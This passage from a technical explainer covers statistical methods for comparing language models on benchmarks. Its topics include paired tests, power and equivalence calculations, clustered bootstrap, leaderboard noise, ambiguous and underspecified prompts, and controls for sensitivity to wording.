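The standard error is 2.7 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured difference, from about −2 to +8 points. On this calculation, B could easily be as good as A or better.

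But both models answered the same questions. Suppose they had the same result on 455 of them. Of the other 45, only A was right on 30 and only B on 15. On each question the difference between them is +1, −1 or 0. The average of the squared differences is 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.09, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance:

√((0.06 + 0.03 − (0.06 − 0.03)²) / 500) ≈ 0.013

The standard error is now 1.3 points, and the interval runs from about 0.4 to 5.6 points. The scores are the same as before, but this calculation accounts for the models mostly succeeding and failing on the same questions.

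An exact version of the test uses only the disagreements. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 in either direction would occur 3.6% of the time, which is the p-value. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach, known as McNemar's test, for checking whether a cheaper way of running a model has made it less accurate. The paper tests only for a loss of accuracy, so it counts only splits against the altered model. That would halve the p-value here to 1.8%, but it is valid only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the results.

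The paired result shows that A is probably more accurate than B on questions like these, in the setup tested. Any difference from half a point to 5 points fits the data well. The result also doesn't rule out a confound, such as a helpful system prompt that only A received.

The number of disagreements alone is not evidence of a difference. The 45 disagreements here are 9% of the questions, less than the 11.5% of tasks on which the coding model in *WatchPoint* disagreed with itself. Two runs of the same model might well disagree on 45 questions, but those disagreements would usually split close to evenly.

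Models with similar scores can also differ in which questions they answer correctly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two copies of a small Qwen model, compressed by different methods, on 1,000 school mathematics questions. Their average scores were only 0.58 points apart, but 9.1% of the answers were right in the first copy and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse. Someone who relies on the model's answers to particular questions would notice these changes. Kübler and colleagues found that answers often change even when nobody has altered the model, so an evaluator should run one copy twice and count how many answers change before attributing such differences to compression.

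### More repeats or more questions

Miller gives a formula that shows what extra answers achieve. For N questions and K answers per question from each model, the squared standard error of the gap is

SE² = (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K) / N

Here ω² is the paired data variance, which measures how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' prediction variances. Adding questions reduces the contribution of all three variances, but repeating the same questions reduces only that of σ_A² and σ_B².

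In the 500-question example, the variance of a single difference was about 0.09. Suppose 0.02 of this is data variance and 0.07 is prediction variance. The standard errors are then:

| Questions | Answers per question | Total answers per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.3 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 0.8 points |
| 500 | 50 | 25,000 | 0.7 points |
| 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.6 points |

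For the same number of answers, asking new questions is always at least as good as repeating old ones. But good questions are scarce, because someone has to write them, check the answers and keep them out of training data, whereas another answer takes only computing time. Repeats make sense when prediction noise is large and no more questions are available. Going from 5 repeats to 50 achieves little here, because data noise already dominates.

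Repeats are also the right choice if the claim concerns one particular task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. The typical spread between identical runs was larger than the range of the six averages. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that ranking the agents reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

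The researchers also tried a larger model from the same family. Its average score was higher by about seven standard errors, but if each model had been run only once, the smaller one would still have scored higher 28% of the time. So a well-established difference between two distributions may be hard to see in a single pair of outputs. The 52 runs measured performance on this task precisely, but they could not show how far it would carry over. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the improvement remained.

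An evaluator can use Miller's formula before the test to work out how many questions it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of δ at the usual 5% level:

N = 7.85 × (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K) / δ²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With the variances above and one answer per question, detecting a 3-point gap takes 785 questions. A test with 500 questions would miss a real gap of that size about four times in ten. With five answers per question, about 300 questions are enough.

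Bjarnason and colleagues did a similar calculation for whole runs of SWE-bench Verified. At the typical spread they observed, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures account only for prediction noise. After 36 runs, an evaluator would know which agent does better on those 500 tasks, but could still be wrong about which does better on other software problems.

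The evaluator has to estimate the variances from a pilot or an earlier test. A common method is to run the whole test a few times and measure the spread of the total scores. Wang recommends calculating the variance within each question and then averaging over questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the common method had about 500 times the variance of estimates from Wang's method. Neither method captures variation from rewording the prompt or from limits on computing resources, unless the evaluator varies those too.

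### Repeated answers are not independent

Treating repeated answers to the same question as independent can understate the standard error. Suppose a model answers 500 questions five times each and scores 78%. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the four extra answers per question add no information, and the correct figure is 1.9 points. The simplest remedy is to average the answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 500 averages.

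The same problem arises whenever questions come in related groups, or clusters. Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and nearly twice the naive one on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages. Kaplan asked each question in six paraphrases and counted the six as one unit.

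A clustered bootstrap handles clusters by resampling, without a special formula. The evaluator draws clusters at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original. All the answers in a cluster stay together, and so do both models' answers to the same question. The evaluator then recalculates the gap and repeats this thousands of times. The standard deviation of the recalculated gaps is the standard error.

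### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing 26 agents in every possible pair takes 325 tests. If all the agents were equally good, testing at the 5% level would still produce about 16 false alarms on average.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/325, the next below 0.05/324, and so on until one fails. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/325, then accepts the largest one that passes and all the smaller ones. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted differences should be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is reasonable for a first look at a large leaderboard, but Holm's method is better if a single false claim would cause serious problems.

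The 30-to-15 split has a p-value of 3.6%, which is significant if it was the only comparison planned. If it were the strongest of ten comparisons, it would fail Holm's test, which would require a p-value below 0.5%. The correction has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, therefore runs all the pairs and corrects for all of them.

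### No detectable difference and shown to be equivalent

Suppose the two models had disagreed on 44 questions, with 22 in each direction. The measured gap would be zero, and no test would find a difference. But the standard error would still be 1.3 points, so a true gap of 2 points either way is quite possible. The result would not show that switching is safe for a company that cannot accept a 2-point loss.

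To show equivalence, the evaluator must first declare a margin, the largest gap that would not matter in practice. The standard procedure then uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that B is worse than A by more than the margin and the other to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. Running each test at the 5% level amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from −2.2 to +2.2 points, which establishes equivalence within 3 points but not within 2.

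Singh gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of success when the true gap is zero:

N = 6.18 × d / m²

Here d is the share of questions on which the models disagree, and m is the margin. With 44 disagreements in 500 questions, a margin of 2 points requires about 1,360 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. A small true gap would raise the number further. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

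An equivalence margin needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models in one group were equivalent. That group differed from another by 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference would hardly affect anyone's choice of model. The paper also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points for readers with other standards.

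If nobody has set a margin in advance, the evaluator can still report which differences the data rule out. Zhang and Yang did this for their AI judges and declined to call the results equivalence. Where the range of differences not ruled out was too wide to be useful, they called the result inconclusive.

Two sets of scores can differ detectably and still pass an equivalence test. *NOLLI* (2026) compared twelve models' scores on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models had a detectable gap between the languages, but none of those gaps was larger than 4.8 points, and all twelve models passed the test.

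### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, and each agent attempts each task at least five times. A 2026 reanalysis of its public results covered 26 agents and 52,104 attempts, using a bootstrap clustered by task. It could not distinguish the two agents in 24 of the 25 neighbouring pairs in the ranking. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. Treating every attempt as independent would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide, and many of the gaps would have looked more certain than they were.

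Adjacent entries in any ranking are the hardest to tell apart. Of all 325 pairs of agents, 77% differed detectably after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The leaderboard can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but it is a poor guide to whether the sixth-place agent is better than the seventh.

The reanalysis describes the remaining 23% of pairs as "statistically equivalent", but it tested for differences and declared no equivalence margin, so the correct description is "not distinguishable". If failing to find a difference proved equivalence, a very small test would be the easiest way to prove it. Nearly every agent is also indistinguishable from the next one down, so a chain of such "equivalences" would connect agents that clearly differ.

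Suppose two agents' success rates on a task, averaged over attempts, typically differ by about 22 percentage points in either direction. This gives a variance of 0.05 per task. Putting that variance in place of d in Singh's formula gives a margin of about 6 points for 89 tasks, which is wider than the range from 5th to 13th place. Some of the 75 or so pairs may be equivalent for practical purposes, but this leaderboard probably could not show that for any margin that would matter to someone choosing between them.

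The reanalysis attributes the noise in the gap between agents to the small number of tasks rather than to inconsistent agents, because 50% to 80% of the variation in an agent's results was between tasks. That argument is incomplete because, as Wang found, much of the variation between tasks cancels when two agents attempt the same ones. A figure for one agent therefore doesn't show which source of noise is larger in the gap between two. The conclusion may still be right, since averaging five or more attempts removed most of the prediction noise.

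Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1 lists its May and June 2026 leaders at 83.4% ± 2.2 and 83.1% ± 2.0. Wang criticises the benchmark's creators for basing their intervals on prediction noise alone. By a rough calculation, if 65% of the variation is between tasks, five attempts at each of 89 tasks give a 95% interval of about ±2 points from prediction noise, close to the published figures. Including data noise widens it to between ±6 and ±7 points. Comparing two agents task by task would narrow the interval for the gap between them, but readers can't do that from the two published scores.

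Better tasks do not solve the problem if there are still few of them. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, including some whose instructions did not match their tests. Terminal-Bench 3.0 is much harder but was released with just 74 tasks, and its top two entries scored 34.4% and 33.8%. That gap equals less than half a task. With the same variance of 0.05 per task, a benchmark would need about 11,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

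## Ambiguous and underspecified tasks

A difference between two models can be too large to explain by chance and still be unrelated to ability, because the request may allow more than one good answer. The archery question in OpenAI's announcement left out why the user wanted the calculations, and the two versions differed mainly in how they handled that omission.

A request is ambiguous if it has more than one reading. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Robert Borden held the office until July of that year and Arthur Meighen held it afterwards, so the answer depends on what "in 1920" means.

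Unlike an ambiguous request, an underspecified one has one clear meaning but leaves out requirements, so the model fills them in with its own defaults. "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July" is easy to understand, but it doesn't state whether the plan should cover visas, the summer weather or the traveller's budget. The example comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which describes underspecified prompts as ones where "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible".

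Underspecification seems to be much more common than ambiguity. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label 3,580 requests from five datasets used to compare chatbots. Each request could receive more than one label. GPT-4o labelled 76% as open-ended and 18% as missing essential information, but fewer than 2% as having several possible meanings.

### From readings to scores

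A model's answers to an ambiguous request are a mixture of its answers under each reading:

P(answer | request) = Σ P(reading | request) × P(answer | request, reading)

The probability that a model gives a particular answer is a sum over all readings of the task, where each term multiplies how often the model takes a reading by how likely it is to give that answer under that reading. The formula assumes that each answer follows exactly one reading, but some answers don't. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work in which models responded to underspecified requests by hedging, refusing or asking for clarification. An evaluator can add a category to the sum for each of these responses.

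Suppose a test uses requests with two readings, and its grader accepts only one of them. Models A and B are both right 90% of the time when they take the graded reading, and never when they take the other. A takes the graded reading 90% of the time and B takes it 40% of the time. Their scores are:

- A: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 81%
- B: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 36%

The 45-point gap comes entirely from the choice of reading. If the evaluator rewrites the requests so that only the graded reading is possible, both models score 90%.

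Clarifying the requests also reduces prediction noise. If the probabilities are the same for every question, model B's prediction variance falls from about 0.23 (0.36 × 0.64) on the original requests to 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) on the clarified ones. Much of the apparently random variation in B's answers came from B switching between readings of the same request.

The same formula works for underspecified requests if a set of defaults replaces each "reading". Two models may explain visa rules equally well, but if one includes them in nine out of ten travel plans and the other in four, a grader that looks for visa advice will score the models very differently.

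### Splitting a gap into readings and performance

Real models usually differ both in the readings they take and in how well they do on each. Demographers and economists have a standard method for problems of this kind, the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Two countries' death rates, for example, can differ because one population is older or because people of the same age die at different rates. For two models, write p for how often a model takes a reading and s for how often its answers on that reading satisfy the grader:

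gap = Σ (p_A − p_B) × (s_A + s_B)/2 + Σ (s_A − s_B) × (p_A + p_B)/2

The first sum is the part due to readings, and the second is the part due to performance. In the example above, s is the same for both models on each reading, so the second sum is zero and the first is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, or 45 points.

Now suppose B is the better model on the graded reading:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
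| Takes the graded reading | 90% | 40% |
| Right when it does | 80% | 95% |
| Score on the original request | 72% | 38% |
| Score on the clarified request | 80% | 95% |

A leads by 34 points on the original request. Differences in how the models read the request contribute 0.5 × 0.875, or about +44 points, and differences in performance contribute −0.15 × 0.65, or about −10 points. A is therefore the weaker model despite its lead, and the 34 points don't measure skill.

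As with models and scaffolds, the exact split depends on a convention. The formula averages the two models' values, which for two factors gives the Shapley value. Weighting the difference in readings by B's accuracy alone would give +47.5 and −13.5, and weighting it by A's alone would give +40 and −6. In all three versions, B performs better on the graded reading.

The evaluator estimates p by labelling which reading each answer took, and s by testing the models on clarified requests. This assumes that clarifying a request changes only the reading. The evaluator can check the assumption by comparing p × s with the original score. For B, 0.40 × 0.95 gives 38%. If B had scored 25% on the original request, something else about the wording must have lowered its score. On a test with many questions, the readings differ from one question to the next, so the evaluator should split the gap for each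 question and then average the parts.

### An experiment with two rules

A very small change to a request can change how a model interprets it. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists of two numbers and had it infer from worked examples which number to pick. Their main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with downloadable weights.

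In the control prompts, the examples were [2, 5] → 2 and [3, 4] → 4, which fit the rule "pick the even number" but not "pick the first number". In the ambiguous prompts, the second example became [4, 3] → 4, so both rules fit. Both sets of prompts ended with the same new lists, such as [1, 6], and only the even number counted as correct. Accuracy was 94% with the control prompts and 0% with the ambiguous ones.

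The control result shows that the model could infer and apply the intended rule. Choosing between the two rules at random would have scored about half, so a score of zero means that the model consistently preferred the other rule. The paper treats these answers as failures, but the examples supported both rules equally well. If the first number had been marked correct, the same answers would presumably have received nearly full marks. A second model that happened to prefer even numbers would have scored much higher on this test without being any better at inferring rules.

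The researchers also studied the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, by translating each head's output into the words it most strongly favoured. Some heads produced words that describe the task, such as "first", "starting" and "beginning" when the task was to pick the first number. With the ambiguous prompts, fewer of the heads linked to the even-number rule were active, and more of those linked to the first-number rule were.

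They found a similar pattern in a task that matched products to their producers. One example was "Hwasong-6: North Korea", a missile for which "North Korea" could be read as either the producer or the country. Given this example, the model answered "America" for the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, instead of the intended "Dodge". The heads linked to producers became weaker and those linked to countries became stronger.

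This suggests that the two readings correspond to different internal states, which compete before the model produces an answer. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and for the ambiguous prompts it shows only a correlation. Elsewhere in the paper, they corrected some failed prompts by strengthening the heads for the intended task, so a causal role is plausible. The evidence from the number lists is weaker than that from the products, because the heads linked to the even-number rule favoured words like "pair", "two" and "duo", which could just describe a list of two numbers.

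### Unstated requirements when the model changes

An update can change a model's defaults without making it less able to follow instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues tested whether a model change is more likely to break requirements that a prompt leaves out than those it states. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, with the selection rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. Programs or an AI judge checked each answer against all 20. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts agreed with about 96% of them.

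In 41% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did well on formatting, such as opening with a summary, but poorly on requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning about the weather.

The researchers then compared three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 and three of Llama 3 70B. When a requirement was unstated, the share of answers meeting it fell by more than 20 percentage points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. Between the May and August versions of GPT-4o, for example, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. The pattern was similar for health advice and lesson planning, with rates of 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones.

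Chance probably explains few of these falls. Each rate came from 100 test inputs, so the standard error of a change is at most about 7 points. The comparison may understate the problem, because if a model rarely met a requirement by default, the rate had little room to fall. But for more than nine in ten unstated requirements, the rate did not fall this much. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves, so the rates in real products could differ.

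Stating every requirement makes a prompt less ambiguous, but models follow requirements less reliably when the list is long. They met a requirement about 99% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 stated together, the average fell to 85% for GPT-4o and 80% for Llama 3.3 70B. A developer who moves to a new version therefore has to test both stated and unstated requirements and decide which unstated ones to add to the prompt.

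A prompt can also leave the form of the answer unstated. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that explained the task and listed the allowed answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2–3% across the explicit ones. So some of the variation that evaluators attribute to wording comes from leaving the task unclear rather than from sensitivity to rewording that keeps the meaning. But on AG News, a test of sorting news stories by topic, every model did worse with the explicit prompts when the researchers scored the probabilities of the labels.

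### Finding the readings

An evaluator who suspects that a gap comes from different readings can proceed in five steps:

1. Sample many answers from each model, at the temperature users will get.
2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Have several people list the possible readings before they see any answers.
4. Rewrite the request once for each reading.
5. Test both models on every rewrite, and again on the original request.

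To group answers by meaning, the evaluator puts two answers together if each implies the other. "It was Meighen" and "Arthur Meighen held the office" belong in one group, and "Robert Borden" belongs in another. A person or a language model can make these judgements. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups. In its simplest form it is

H = −Σ cₖ log cₖ

where cₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If six out of ten name Meighen and four name Borden, H is about 0.67, using natural logarithms. Without grouping, ten differently worded answers would give an entropy of 2.30, even if they all named the same man. When the provider reveals token probabilities, the evaluator can use those as well as the counts.

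High semantic entropy shows that a model's answers differ in meaning, but not why. The model may be switching between readings of the request, or it may not know the answer. The request may also have more than one correct answer, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."

Low semantic entropy doesn't rule out ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) built 539 sets of three matched questions: one with a single answer, one with several acceptable answers, and an ambiguous one that nobody could answer without more information. In one set, a question named three European football competitions and asked which club was the first to win them all, while its ambiguous counterpart referred only to "those tournaments". Five models almost always picked one interpretation of each ambiguous question and answered consistently. By the usual measures, including semantic entropy, they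 appeared more certain on these questions than on the ones they got wrong.

The models almost never asked for clarification, perhaps partly because the prompt told them to answer in one sentence and provide only the answer. Those instructions could have discouraged a model that would normally ask which tournaments the user meant.

It therefore helps to pool the answers from both models. If A always names Meighen and B always names Borden, each has an entropy of zero, but the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.69. *CLAIM* (2026) similarly uses disagreement among several models to decide when a system should ask the user a question. The pooled entropy shows that the models disagree, but people still have to work out whether both answers are reasonable.

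### Asking people what the request means

Asking a model whether a request is ambiguous is not a reliable way to find out. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on sentences like "The man saw the woman with the telescope", in which either person could have the telescope. The models were right about whether such sentences were ambiguous only 36% to 53% of the time, and the highest-scoring model answered "yes" almost every time.

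Simple classifiers trained on the internal states of these models detected ambiguity with about 90% accuracy, so the models seem to have had information they didn't use in their answers. But the classifiers were trained and tested on variations of a single sentence, and may have learned only which words name something a person can look through. Larger models have trouble with ambiguity too. When GPT-5 drafted 592 ambiguous questions for *Why Don't You Know?*, people had to edit 218 of them and reject another 26.

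Disagreement among human annotators is useful evidence if they are asked what the request means, not just which answer they prefer. If people who know the dates of both prime ministers still disagree about what "in 1920" means, the request is ambiguous. If they all interpret it one way and a model interprets it another, the model has made an error on a clear request. The share of annotators who choose each reading also gives a rough estimate of how many users intend it, provided the annotators resemble the users.

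People also disagree because they are careless, because the subject is hard or because their tastes differ. Giving them the clarified request helps separate these causes from ambiguity, since it should reduce the disagreement that ambiguity causes. Malaviya and colleagues had three people judge each pair of answers, with and without details about what the user wanted. When both the models and the judges had the details, agreement rose from 66% to 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B. For the two other pairs of models, it rose by only 3 to 5 points, and the increases were not statistically significant. Missing details were probably only one reason the judges disagreed.

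Labels that mark ambiguous questions also contain information that entropy doesn't capture. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding these labels to measures of a model's uncertainty improved predictions of its errors for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure tested.

### Clarify and retest

Nan and colleagues tested whether clarification has the expected effect. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept the questions whose answers had high entropy. A second model then read each set of ten answers and judged whether the disagreement came from an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. Finally, the researchers clarified every question and sampled ten new answers to each.

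On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that often have several readings, entropy for Llama 3 8B fell by 37% where the second model had diagnosed ambiguity and by 24% where it had diagnosed missing knowledge. Entropy fell more for diagnosed ambiguity in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was sometimes small. For GPT-3.5 on a set of school science questions, entropy fell by 28% and 24%, respectively.

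Entropy thus fell considerably even where ambiguity was supposedly not the problem. One reason may be that a clearer question is easier to answer. Another is that the researchers selected questions because their first ten answers disagreed strongly. Some of that disagreement was due to chance, so a second sample would tend to show less of it even without clarification. The evaluator should therefore also rerun the original request and attribute to clarification only the additional fall in entropy on the clarified version.

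Each rewrite should also allow only one reading, unlike an ordinary paraphrase. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) estimates ambiguity from how much a model's answers vary across paraphrases. If a model always answered Meighen, this estimate would be low, even though every paraphrase of "in 1920" could still have both readings. Replacing the phrase with "in March 1920" would show whether the model could also answer Borden.

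### Why a consistent wrong answer proves little

Models can repeat plain mistakes, so the same wrong answer every time does not show that a model understood the question differently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that semantic entropy wrongly marks these repeated wrong answers as reliable.

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven models to sort sentences from medical research into four types, such as statements of direct cause and statements of correlation. The prompt defined each type, so a hidden second reading is an unlikely explanation for errors. A Qwen model gave most of its choices a probability above 95%, but only 33% were right, compared with 25% for random guessing. Several other models spread their probabilities almost evenly over the options, but their accuracy was also close to chance, so the even spread is not clear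 evidence of ambiguity.

Ambiguity would be a much better explanation if the wrong answer were correct under a reading that people listed without seeing that answer, and if the model switched to the graded answer when a rewrite ruled that reading out. The number-list experiment nearly meets both conditions. In a list like [1, 6], where the even number is the graded answer, the only other number is 1, which fits "pick the first number". Accuracy was 94% when the examples excluded that rule.

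### A nuisance or a real difference

If a gap remains after many repeats of the original request but disappears when the evaluator clarifies the request, there are two reasonable ways to interpret the gap.

On the first view, the gap is a nuisance. A test of mathematics or programming is meant to measure whether a model can solve the problem, and a model that solved a different but equally reasonable reading of it has not shown a lack of skill. This view is right for claims about capability, and for a company whose staff will write detailed instructions, because the staff can state the reading they want.

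On the second view, the gap is a real difference between the models, because users experience it. People often write short requests and don't know which details they have left out. If an update makes a travel assistant stop mentioning visas, its users are worse off even if the new version would explain them perfectly when asked. This view is right for someone choosing a model to handle requests as people actually write them, or checking whether an update will disrupt an existing product.

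The second view doesn't make the model with the higher score the better one, because that depends on what users mean. Return to the models that scored 81% and 36%, and suppose they are also right 90% of the time on the other reading, judged by what that reading asks for. If a share q of users mean the graded reading, the models satisfy these shares of users:

- A: 0.9 × (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q))
- B: 0.9 × (0.4q + 0.6(1 − q))

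If half the users intend each reading, models A and B each satisfy 45% of users. If 80% intend the graded reading, A satisfies 67% and B 40%. If 20% intend it, A satisfies 23% and B 50%. The original test would give A 81% and B 36% in all three cases.

Defaults can also suit some users better than others. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's default answers suited different kinds of people. The answers seemed to suit Western, better-off and younger or middle-aged users best, and people with basic knowledge of the subject better than experts. Human ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with Gemini's on the three characteristics the researchers checked, so the finding is tentative.

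The same researchers found that adding details about the user can change which model judges prefer. Without those details, a panel of AI judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When both the models and the judges had the details, the panel preferred GPT-4o by 68% to 32%. Human judges also reversed their preference, but they compared far fewer answers. Their percentages work out to 40 to 33 in favor of Gemini without the details and 48 to 30 in favor of GPT-4o with them, and the first lead could easily be due to chance.

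Part of the reversal came from giving the AI judges the details. When they had the details but the models did not, they already preferred GPT-4o's default answers, by 54% to 46%, while the human judges still preferred Gemini's. The details also gave the models more instructions to follow, so the final result reflects how well the models adapt to a user as well as the effect of a clearer request. To distinguish these effects, an evaluator should report scores on the original and clarified requests separately and give the judges the same information in both cases.

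## Separating a real effect from sensitivity to wording

Even an unambiguous request can be phrased in many ways. An evaluator who compares two models with a single prompt has sampled only one of those phrasings, however many questions the test contains. The result shows which model does better with that phrasing, but the other model may do better with another.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 formats, at temperature zero. Some formats differed only in whether letters or digits labelled the options. Gemma 4 31B scored highest with letters and Qwen3-14B with digits, in all six option orders tested. In the formats where Qwen3-14B scored highest, its median lead was about 100 questions, or nearly 3 percentage points. Lin describes a similar result for moral dilemmas, where changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case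 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the GPT models' apparent preferences.

### How much variation comes from the prompt

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to list creative uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote ten prompts and collected 100 answers from each model to each prompt, or 12,000 in total. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each answer. They then split each score into parts:

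score = overall mean + model + prompt + model–prompt pair + remainder

The remainder is the variation among answers from one model to one prompt. The shares of the total variance were:

| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Particular model–prompt pairs | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

The 36% for prompts reflects changes in strategy as well as wording. Five of the ten prompts used a different strategy from the basic prompt, such as telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet or warning it against generic ideas. Four others made only minor changes, including a rewording and some typing errors, and their originality scores were about the same as for the basic prompt. Ten paraphrases would probably have produced a much smaller share. The strategies also affected the ranking. Grok 4.1 came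 first with the "most creative person" prompt but fell as low as 11th with others, while Gemini 3 Pro was always first or second.

The percentages also depend on the task. The plastic-bottle study used one object and one kind of creative exercise, so none of the variance could come from differences in task difficulty. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, most of the variance comes from some questions being harder than others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that prompt wording and its interactions explained only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU, and that average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. In the plastic-bottle study, the "model" share also includes each provider's default settings, and the prompts never asked for as many ideas as possible.

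### An edit changes more than one thing

Sensitivity to wording can also mislead an evaluator who edits a prompt to find out what a model responds to. To test for gender bias in diagnosis, for example, the evaluator might change "male" to "female" and "he" to "she", then count how many diagnoses change. But the edit changes the wording as well as the patient's gender, and either could change the diagnosis. Researchers in causal inference call this a compound treatment, because it combines the factor of interest with something else.

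*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of gender and wording on 919 medical exam questions about diagnosis whose answers should not depend on the patient's gender. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Rewording one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed 14.1%, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). Without the rewording test, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of bias.

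A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender probably had some effect of its own, but one much smaller than 7.4%.

### The paraphrase baseline

The rewording plays the role of a placebo in a drug trial. It shows how much the output changes when the text changes but the factor of interest does not. The procedure has five steps:

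1. Measure what share of the prompt's tokens the targeted edit changes.
2. Have another model paraphrase the original prompt, changing about the same share of tokens and keeping the meaning.
3. Run the original, edited and paraphrased prompts, and record the probability of each possible answer.
4. For each question, calculate how far the edit moved the probabilities and how far the paraphrase moved them.
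5. Test whether the edit moved them further on average.

The second step matters because larger rewordings change more answers. Yang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether patients could manage their condition at home. Paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the decisions, and paraphrases that altered 60% changed 14%.

For the fourth step, they recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the answer probabilities before and after a change, and M is the average of the two, then

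JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over the possible answers. JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets of answers don't overlap. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the JSD is about 0.02. A count of changed answers would miss this shift because "yes" is still the more likely answer.

The final step is a paired test. For question i, the difference is

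Δᵢ = JSD(original, edited) − JSD(original, paraphrased)

A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of Δᵢ is above zero. In simulations, JSD detected moderate effects far more often than counts of changed answers did. But JSD requires token probabilities, which many providers don't reveal, and it works only when there is a short list of possible answers. An evaluator without token probabilities can sample each prompt many times and compare how often each answer appears.

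### What survives the control

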